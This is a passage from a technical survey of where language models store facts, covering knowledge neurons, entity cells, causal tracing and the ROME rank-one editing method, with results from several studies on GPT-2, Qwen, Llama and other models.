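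Christiano's most interesting objection, about amplification, is that if a neuron has a large gradient on a prompt, doubling its activation will raise the probability of the answer whether or not the neuron helps retrieve a fact. The 2022 control, which used highly active neurons, doesn't answer this objection. It shows that the scoring method finds more influential neurons than activation does, but he was already willing to accept that the neurons had influence. Separating influence from storage would require a comparison with neurons that affect the answer just as much but that nobody thinks store it.

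A small test on GPT-2 Small suggests that some neurons score highly whatever the fact. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied integrated gradients to the model's last MLP layer and listed the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the lists, despite answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Switching off each prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons mostly push the model towards common words such as "the", and that they regulate the output without storing facts. So a high score evidently doesn't show whether a neuron stores a fact or regulates the output. Comparing paraphrases wouldn't filter these neurons out, because a neuron that scores highly on every prompt also scores highly on every paraphrase. The test covers one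 layer of one small model, and the low overlap in BERT shows that the problem was much less severe there.

The updating experiment improved most between the versions. In 2021 it consisted of three examples, such as changing Steve Jobs's employer from Microsoft to Apple. Christiano suspected that the team had picked them because they worked, and noted that all three replaced a wrong answer with the right one, which BERT probably considered likely already. The later version's success rate of 34.4% shows that the method works in more than a few chosen cases, but it doesn't rule out his other explanation, that adding the vector for "Apple" to the value of any neuron active on the prompt should push the model towards saying "Apple". To test this, the control should have used neurons as active as the knowledge neurons instead of random ones, since many random neurons will be nearly inactive on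 a given prompt, and changing the value of an inactive neuron does nothing.

### Knowledge neurons as an editing method

The ROME paper tested knowledge-neuron editing on a larger model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. For the test it introduced CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to write into a model. An edit counted as effective if the model then assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The false answer was already more probable for 22.2% of the statements before any editing, compared with 28.7% after knowledge-neuron edits and 100% after ROME edits.

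In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stricter standard, requiring the model to produce the new answer. They tested T5-XL, which has three billion weights, and GPT-J on CounterFact and on zsRE, an older set of factual questions.

| Model and dataset | Gives the new answer | Also when reworded | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, zsRE | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
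| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |

The results are worst in the last row, where the edits almost never produced the intended answer but changed about 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The second column is more favorable to the method than it seems, because it is close to the first in every row. This means that an edit that works usually works for a rewording too.

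These failures count against knowledge neurons as a tool, but less clearly against the claim that the neurons hold facts. The method could find the right neurons and then edit them badly. Its edits assume that a neuron's value vector is in the same space as the output vocabulary's embeddings, which is at best roughly true.

*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the location itself. It searched for the neurons of each wording of a fact separately and measured what share of all the neurons found turned up for more than one wording. It used three scoring methods, including the original one, and classed a fact as inconsistent if this share was below a low threshold. Facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent made up 42% of the total in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. In LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent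 fact almost never carried over to the others, with a score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. So for most facts in that model, the method doesn't find a handful of neurons that could be removed without harming much else.

### One neuron for one person

The strongest recent evidence for the localist side comes from Yona and colleagues, who looked for neurons that represent a particular person, place or other entity, whatever the question about it, rather than individual facts. They call these neurons entity cells, after neuroscience's grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that represents one particular person, such as one's grandmother.

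Dai and colleagues had held the fact constant and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues held the entity constant and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and converted it into a number $z$, which measures how far it lies above or below the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, in standard deviations. They then ranked all neurons in the model by a stability score,

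$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top-ranked neuron is the candidate for the entity.

The score depends heavily on consistency. A neuron with $z$ values of 20 and 25 on two prompts scores about 200, while one with 10 and 10.01 scores about 20,000. The study used only two prompts per entity, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it examined most closely, has more than 500,000 neurons. Some will have nearly equal values on both prompts by chance, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a neuron represents the entity.

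The results are hard to explain by chance, however. Yona and colleagues searched seven models for the neurons linked to 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers, where an even spread would have put about a fifth. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. Spellings of "Paris" in several scripts also shared a neuron. A version of the model further trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

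To test whether the model needs these cells, the team multiplied a cell's activation by numbers down to −3. For the Obama cell, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test, meaning that recall fell substantially for the matching entity while the model otherwise continued to work. But multiplying by −3 subtracts three times what the cell normally adds, so recall might fail even if the model could manage without the cell. The test is therefore weaker evidence of necessity than an ordinary ablation.

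In the injection experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal state at "X" to an average over many entities. Then they activated the neuron for one entity, such as Obama. They counted a success if the beginning of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. This happened in 63.3% of cases with the correct neuron, compared with 1.8% both with another entity's neuron and with the average state alone. One neuron worked almost as well as five, with 41 of 79 entities passing on a single neuron and 42 on the top five.

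The wrong-cell control makes this result convincing, but the 63.3% is a share of only 109 selected questions. The team tested only the 131 entities whose cells had passed the suppression test, with two questions each, and kept the 109 of those 262 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The 69 successes are about a quarter of the 262. The team also tried nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

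### Names, entities and other models

Some cells may represent words more than entities. In the full list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method takes its measurements at the last token of the name. The list also includes films whose titles are everyday words, such as "Up" and "Cars", and a prompt like "The origin of Up" gives little indication that "Up" is a film. But a cell that responds to "Paris" in several scripts must represent something more abstract than a string of letters, so the cells are probably a mixture.

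Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. In 2005, a team recording from epilepsy patients reported neurons that responded to pictures of one celebrity and to almost none of the other pictures shown. Members of that team later argued that these were not grandmother cells. A recording session covers few neurons and few pictures, so finding any match at all suggests that each neuron responds to many things and that many neurons respond to each thing. Researchers can inspect every neuron in a language model, but 200 famous entities are still a tiny fraction of those it stores facts about, so a neuron that responds to only one of them may also respond to many obscure entities.

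The effects are also much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the same 200 entities had a cell that passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed an injection test with up to five cells.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
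| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave noisier results. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might be responsible, but didn't test this. So far, single-neuron access to well-known entities has been established in one model but appears only occasionally in most others.

### Recognizing an entity and knowing a fact about it

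Even an entity cell that works perfectly marks an entity and does not store a particular fact about it. Suppressing the Obama cell impairs the model's recall of facts about Obama in general, and activating it helps the model answer whichever question about him is asked. The cell therefore fails the test of specificity as the store of any one fact. The search was very unlikely to find any other kind of neuron, because the stability score penalizes a neuron that is active for questions about Obama's spouse but not for questions about his birthplace.

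Finding a cell for an entity does not show where the facts about that entity are stored. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealized case in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight in its value stores the fact by connecting the neuron to an output that means "in San Francisco". The paper notes that real features rarely match single neurons so neatly. A value has thousands of entries, so one entity cell could in principle supply many facts. Alternatively, the cell may only identify Obama, and later layers may supply "Michelle". The cells' early position in the network fits this second possibility well. Yona and colleagues favor it and describe the cells as access points to distributed circuits, but their experiments do not rule out the possibility that the cells supply the facts themselves.

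They also made one exploratory attempt to change a single fact, the name of Obama's spouse. They optimized a whole vector at the Obama cell's layer instead of adjusting the cell itself, and they had to include an explicit penalty for changing other facts about Obama, such as his birthplace and party. A single neuron has only one activation to turn up or down, which is enough to control whether the model represents Obama, but not enough to change his spouse's name while leaving the other facts as they were.

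## What does causal tracing show about where facts are recalled?

Unlike attribution methods, which start from single neurons, causal tracing starts from the residual stream. It shows at which tokens and layers the stream carries the information the model needs for its answer. Meng and colleagues developed it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect.

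### Three runs of the same prompt

Their example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the state of the stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" remain intact, so the prompt still needs a place to complete it, but the model has lost most of the information about which landmark the prompt describes.

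The third run starts with the same noise. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the residual stream with the state saved from the clean run, then lets the run finish. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that state carried enough information to make up for the noise elsewhere. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a grid of effects on the probability of "Seattle".

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}(o)$ its probability when the experimenter restores the state at token $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect of the noise is

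$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

and the indirect effect, or tracing effect, of the state is

$$\text{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

If the three probabilities were 0.60, 0.10 and 0.35, the total effect would be 0.50 and the tracing effect 0.25, so restoring that state would undo half the damage.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng's team traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten draws of noise per prompt. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, so the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

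Some of the most influential states were in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. This "late site" is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from there. The new finding was an "early site" in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le" in the example). Its effect peaked at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

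The early site is at "le" partly because of the architecture, since "le" is the first token at which the model can have the whole name. The site's depth is also weaker evidence of a lookup than it seems. In the lowest layers, the state at "le" contains little more than a fragment that occurs in thousands of words. Attention then brings in the rest of the name, and in later layers it carries information to the end of the prompt. These two transfers would make the tracing effect rise and then fall even if the model never looked up a city at "le".

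Meng and colleagues therefore traced the outputs of the MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect, which peaked at about 8 points around layer 32.

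They then tested whether the MLP layers were needed at the early site. They again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. So a clean state low in the network needs the MLP layers above it to process it, and further up that processing is largely complete.

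This is the paper's best evidence that the MLP layers do something important at the subject rather than merely pass information along. Its weakness is that freezing an MLP layer in its corrupted state removes the layer's contribution to "Seattle" but also adds whatever the layer computed from the garbled name, which may push the model towards another answer.

Severing attention produced no similar change, but that comparison is less informative. The other tokens of the name are still noisy in a restored run, so attention at "le" would bring in mostly noise from them whether or not the experimenter froze it.

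### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that the MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the stream. In their account, these additions accumulate over several layers at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. If so, the city is already present at "le", presumably along with the tower's height and architect.

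The traces fit both this account and one in which the middle layers only identify the Space Needle and later layers supply the city. Adding noise to the name prevents the model from identifying the subject as well as from recalling facts about it. A step that only recognizes the Space Needle would therefore have a large tracing effect, just like a step that retrieves its location. The severing test doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because recognition may also require MLP layers.

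Causal tracing also doesn't examine any weights. If restoring the state at layer 15 brings back "Seattle", the information could have come from that layer or any layer below it. Severing the MLP layers narrows the source to a range of layers, each with thousands of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The claim that these layers store the fact is an inference. Meng and colleagues recognized this and tried to support the claim by editing the weights.

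### Noise or another landmark

Noise of only one standard deviation disrupts the model too little for a trace to show anything clearly. Other kinds of strong noise give smaller effects but a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues also tested whether the last subject token stands out only because the noise stops there. When they corrupted the next token as well, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated at the last subject token.

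A more drastic change is to corrupt the prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example, so that the corrupted prompt was still an ordinary sentence. They built 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

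One possible reason is that the noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the right name, here Mary. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the heads worked as usual with the roles exchanged. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them fully recovered the model's performance after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

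Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, though they do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, they found sharper peaks with swaps. For facts, using swaps weakens the case for a distinct site in the middle layers. The MLP layers at the subject still contribute, but how strongly they stand out depends on what the experimenter compares the clean prompt with.

### Probabilities and windows

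The unit of measurement matters too, because a word's probability does not rise in proportion to its score. Adding 2 to the right answer's score raises its probability to 7% if it started at 1%, but to 76% if it started at 30%. Probability can therefore exaggerate differences between states. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

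They summed the effects of MLP outputs over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

In the top row, the last token matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by the score gap.

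Restoring several MLP layers together also gives a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the two using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiments. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

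Part of this excess may come from measuring effects as probabilities. If two layers each raise the score of an answer by 1, starting from a probability of 5%, each alone adds about 7.5 points but both together add 23. That can't be the whole explanation, because windows usually gave higher peaks with the score gap too. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window of clean outputs may block corrupted information, or that the layers may perform a computation that none of them could complete alone. In the second case, a window would be more accurate than single layers, but it would show that a group of layers recalls the fact jointly, as Meng and colleagues proposed.

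Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, changed pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small and measured the effect on gender bias. Some pairs had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and others had less. They studied bias, not facts, but there is no obvious reason why fact recall would lack such interactions. Tracing one component at a time would miss them.

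### What an average can hide

The two sites are clearest in the average over 1,000 facts. Single facts vary, as some of Meng and colleagues' examples show. When the model predicts the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". Its prediction for the location of Mitsubishi Electric depends on "Mitsubishi". Its prediction for where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on "Madame", which suggests that it is guessing from her being French more than recalling a fact about her. In another example, the model appears to guess that a musician plays the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt, and no group of MLP outputs within the musician's name has a decisive effect.

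The best layer also varies from fact to fact. When the best layer is picked separately for each fact, restoring one state at the last subject token raises the average probability of the answer to 19.5%, which is 11 points above the corrupted run. Restoring layer 15 for every fact raises it by 8.7 points. Some of the difference is luck, because picking the highest of 48 noisy measurements inflates the result.

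Niu and colleagues repeated the procedure on grammatical agreement and could no longer tell an early MLP site from a late attention site. They report that many traces of facts don't show the distinction either, and that their observation also holds for average effects. Not every act of recall follows the two-site pattern, and since Meng's team did find two clear sites on average, the pattern may depend on which facts one traces.

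### Newer models

Later studies have found something like the early site in most models they examined. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a faster, gradient-based approximation of tracing and found two sites in all the language models it tested, although attention contributed to the early site along with the MLP layers. In LLaVA-style models, which feed images into an existing language model, only the late site was active when a picture replaced the name.

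*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides a check on the role of word order. Park and Jo traced LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which produce text by filling in blanks and can use words on both sides of each blank. In a diffusion model, "Space" can draw on the whole name just as "le" can, so the architecture gives the last token no special status. Yet both diffusion models had an early MLP site at the last subject token. One of them, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch. The effects were weaker and more spread out than in LLaMA and Qwen, even for facts the models were equally confident about.

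*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models and found that MLP layers do not always dominate. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs. In Qwen2.5 models and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect, and in some models a stronger one than restoring MLP outputs. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced it by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers.

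Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the severed attention layers, so they switched off the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time. In the Qwen models, switching off early attention substantially reduced the share of the model's 50 top-ranked words that were related to the subject. They conclude that these models store many facts in their early attention layers, but this doesn't follow. Early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens, so without it a model would have trouble identifying the subject, wherever it stored the facts.

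In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most recent profiles. They traced three models, each in a base version and a version with further training, mostly to follow instructions. They restored whole states at the last subject token and divided each tracing effect by the total effect, so 1 means full recovery. The last column shows how quickly the effect declines away from the peak, based on their list of the ten strongest layers.

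| Model | Usable prompts | Peak layer | Effect at peak | Effect at tenth-strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, base | 52 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| OLMo2-7B, instruct | 51 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 62 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 58 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 48 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 14 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

Kwon and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as having the sharpest concentration and OLMo2-7B as spreading recall broadly. Qwen3-8B does have the highest peak, but its effect is spread across many layers. Its tenth-strongest layer still has 63% of the peak effect, slightly more than the 57% in the instruct version of OLMo2-7B. By this measure, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B is the most concentrated, at 28%. A high peak means that one state carries nearly all the information the model needs about the subject, but it doesn't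 show that only a few layers produced that information.

The value of 1.11 may also be unreliable. It means the answer was on average more probable after the repair than in the undamaged run. Dividing by the total effect can produce ratios above 1 when that effect is small, and Kwon and colleagues kept every prompt on which it exceeded one percentage point. With only 41 usable prompts, a few extreme ratios could raise the average considerably.

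Further training moved the peak in Qwen3-8B from layer 8 to layer 14. Probably either the training changed how information about the subject flows through the network, or the peak's location is uncertain, since the base version also has a strong effect (0.70) at layer 14. The facts themselves are unlikely to have moved up six layers, because the model presumably learned most of them before the further training.

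## How does a rank-one edit write a new fact into an MLP layer?

Causal tracing had suggested that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject, and Meng and colleagues tested this by editing a model's weights. If it is true, the right change to one of those layers should change one of those facts, and the model should use the new fact in other sentences without applying it to other subjects. Their method, ROME, changes only the second of the two matrices in a single MLP layer, and it treats that matrix as a kind of memory model proposed in the early 1970s.

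### A memory in one matrix

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors by multiplying each value $v_i$ by its key $k_i$ and adding up the resulting matrices:

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying $M$ by one of the keys gives

$$M k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the second term is zero and the matrix returns exactly $v_j$. Otherwise the output also includes the other values, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_j$. Kohonen called this crosstalk. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the same kind of matrix from neuroscience by assuming that learning changes the connection between two neurons in proportion to the product of their activities. He called the memory interactive because the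 stored items share connections and affect one another.

A better choice of matrix reduces the crosstalk. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) showed that recall can be perfect even when the keys aren't at right angles to each other, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if there are no more keys than each key has entries. With more keys, one can generally only choose the matrix $W$ that minimizes the total squared error. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, this is written $WK \approx V$, and $W$ is a linear associative memory.

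To apply this to an MLP layer, Meng and colleagues take $k$ to be the list of all the neurons' activations at one token and $v$ to be the layer's output there. In GPT-2 XL, $k$ has 6,400 entries and $v$ has 1,600. "Key" has a different meaning in the neuron-by-neuron account, where each neuron has its own key and the matrix holds 6,400 values, one per neuron. The linear view describes the same multiplication but leads to a different way of editing. In this view, a memory pairs a pattern of activity across all the neurons with an output, and every memory uses all the weights. The number of neurons doesn't fix the number of memories, although recall becomes less accurate as memories accumulate.

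### Deriving the update

Assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares memory for its stored pairs. It then satisfies the standard condition for such a solution, $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that

$$\text{minimizes } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The edited layer must map the new key exactly to its value, while changing the existing key-value pairs as little as possible. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already solved this problem for editing image-generating networks. One of its edits made a network put hats on all the horses it generated.

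The solution uses a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each entry of the output. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the condition for $W$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)KK^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$. With $C = KK^\top$, which records how the entries of the stored keys vary together, this becomes

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

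Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the requirement $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the output the editor wants minus the layer's current output. The change to $W$ is a product of two vectors, and therefore a rank-one matrix, so in GPT-2 XL 8,000 numbers determine the changes to about ten million weights. The edit shifts every neuron's value along the same direction $\Lambda$, by an amount that differs from neuron to neuron. The knowledge-neuron method rewrites the values of only a handful of neurons.

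Nobody knows which keys GPT-2 XL has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the layer's activations on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They used all kinds of tokens, not just names, so the formula protects the layer's usual behavior on ordinary text rather than a list of facts. One can derive the same update without treating $W$ as a memory, by finding the change that gives the desired output for $k_*$ while altering the layer's outputs on Wikipedia as little as possible on average. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that training stored the model's facts as key-value pairs fitted by least squares.

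### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a memory holds two keys, (1,0) and (0.6,0.8), and an editor wants to change the output for (1,0) by some vector $d$. The plain method, as in Kohonen's first matrix, is to add $d\,(1,0)$ to the weights. But the dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the output for the second key also changes, by $0.6d$.

ROME's formula uses

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

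The dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ with (1,0) is 1, so the first key's output changes by the full amount. Its dot product with (0.6,0.8) is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the second key's output doesn't change.

With a third key, (0,1), the vector $C^{-1}k_*$ becomes (0.82, −0.24), and after division by 0.82 the leaks are about 0.37 for (0.6,0.8) and −0.29 for (0,1). No update could have brought both leaks to zero, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is at right angles to both of these keys. The formula reduces the sum of the squared leaks to 0.22, from 0.36 for the plain update, but it does so partly by introducing a leak for (0,1), which the plain update would have left untouched.

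A real layer has thousands of dimensions but receives far more distinct inputs than that, so it resembles the case with three keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) describes retrieval from such a memory as fuzzy. After an edit, an input that overlaps with the edited key retrieves part of the new value on top of a mixture of old ones. The edit therefore adds to the old knowledge more than it replaces it.

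### Choosing the key and the value

The formula needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. Suppose the goal is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The key comes from running the name through the model and recording the neurons' activations at "le", its last token, in the layer to be edited. These activations vary with the words that come before the name, so ROME averages them over several contexts:

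$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a short random text that the model generated. According to the detailed settings, Meng and colleagues used 20 of these texts, each five or ten tokens long. Leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score in their main test from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding longer ones made almost no difference.

The key doesn't encode the relation, because the words "is in the city of" come after the name. *SUIT* (2025) describes the key as encoding the entity and the value as encoding the relation and the attribute. So the layer will produce the new value whenever the text mentions the Space Needle, even in a sentence about its height.

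To find $v_*$, ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that gives the right answer when it replaces the layer's output at "le". It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term rewards a high probability for the new answer $o_*$, "Paris", after the prompt $p$. The second term measures how much the model's predictions change after a neutral prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". It is there to keep the tower a tower. This step leaves the weights alone, and the formula then writes the finished pair into the matrix. On GPT-2 XL, the whole edit takes about two seconds.

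The search finds whatever $v_*$ makes the later layers produce "Paris", rather than reading the vector from somewhere in the model. This vector may override what other layers contribute. The second term also does not always protect the subject. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

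The code that Meng and colleagues released doesn't exactly follow their formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) discovered this in *Rebuilding ROME* while investigating why a single edit sometimes made a model collapse into repeating one word. The code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the collapses. It hardly changed the overall score for separate edits to GPT-2 XL (89.18 instead of 89.35) and raised the score for GPT-J from 89.32 to 92.22, so the published results for single facts don't depend on the mistake.

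The corrected version still has trouble with the facts that used to cause collapses. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the subjects of these facts have very different keys with and without preceding text, so an edit made with the averaged key often fails on a bare prompt. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 91% in Llama 2 7B.

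### Results on CounterFact

In older tests, the fact to be added was often one the model already rated as likely. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from 21,919 records of false statements that start out improbable. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The rewrite score, which they call efficacy, is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on rewordings of that prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighborhood score measures how often the true answer remains more probable for similar subjects, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which is also in Ankara. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any of them is low.

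The table shows results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning trains one MLP matrix further on the new statement. Constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight can change. MEND uses an additional network trained to turn training signals into edits.

| Method | Overall | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
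| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Almost any method can make the model produce the new fact. Plain fine-tuning also changes its answers about related subjects, while constrained fine-tuning often fails when the prompt is reworded. ROME avoids both problems, and its score on related subjects is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. These scores only measure which of two answers is more probable, the new false one or the original true one. After a ROME edit, the false answer's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points, and by 62.7 points on reworded prompts.

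The generated texts show the same difference. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME version of GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine and still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The MEND version described Millikan as working in medicine too. When 15 volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts and judged which was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as that of constrained fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

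These comparisons show that ROME is a good editor, but they give little evidence about where facts are stored, because the methods did not edit the same layer. ROME edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. For fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues tried different layers on 50 examples and chose layer 1 for the plain version and layer 0 for the constrained one. In GPT-J they chose layers 21 and 0, respectively. None of these fine-tuning layers is in the range that causal tracing had identified. If the middle layers were the natural place to change a fact, we might expect fine-tuning to work best there too.

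### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues tested location more directly by running ROME on GPT-2 XL many times, varying the token that supplied the key and the layer they edited. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, paraphrase and neighborhood results were both best in the middle layers, and generalization to other wordings peaked at layer 18. In the causal traces, the effect of restoring MLP outputs had peaked at about layer 17.

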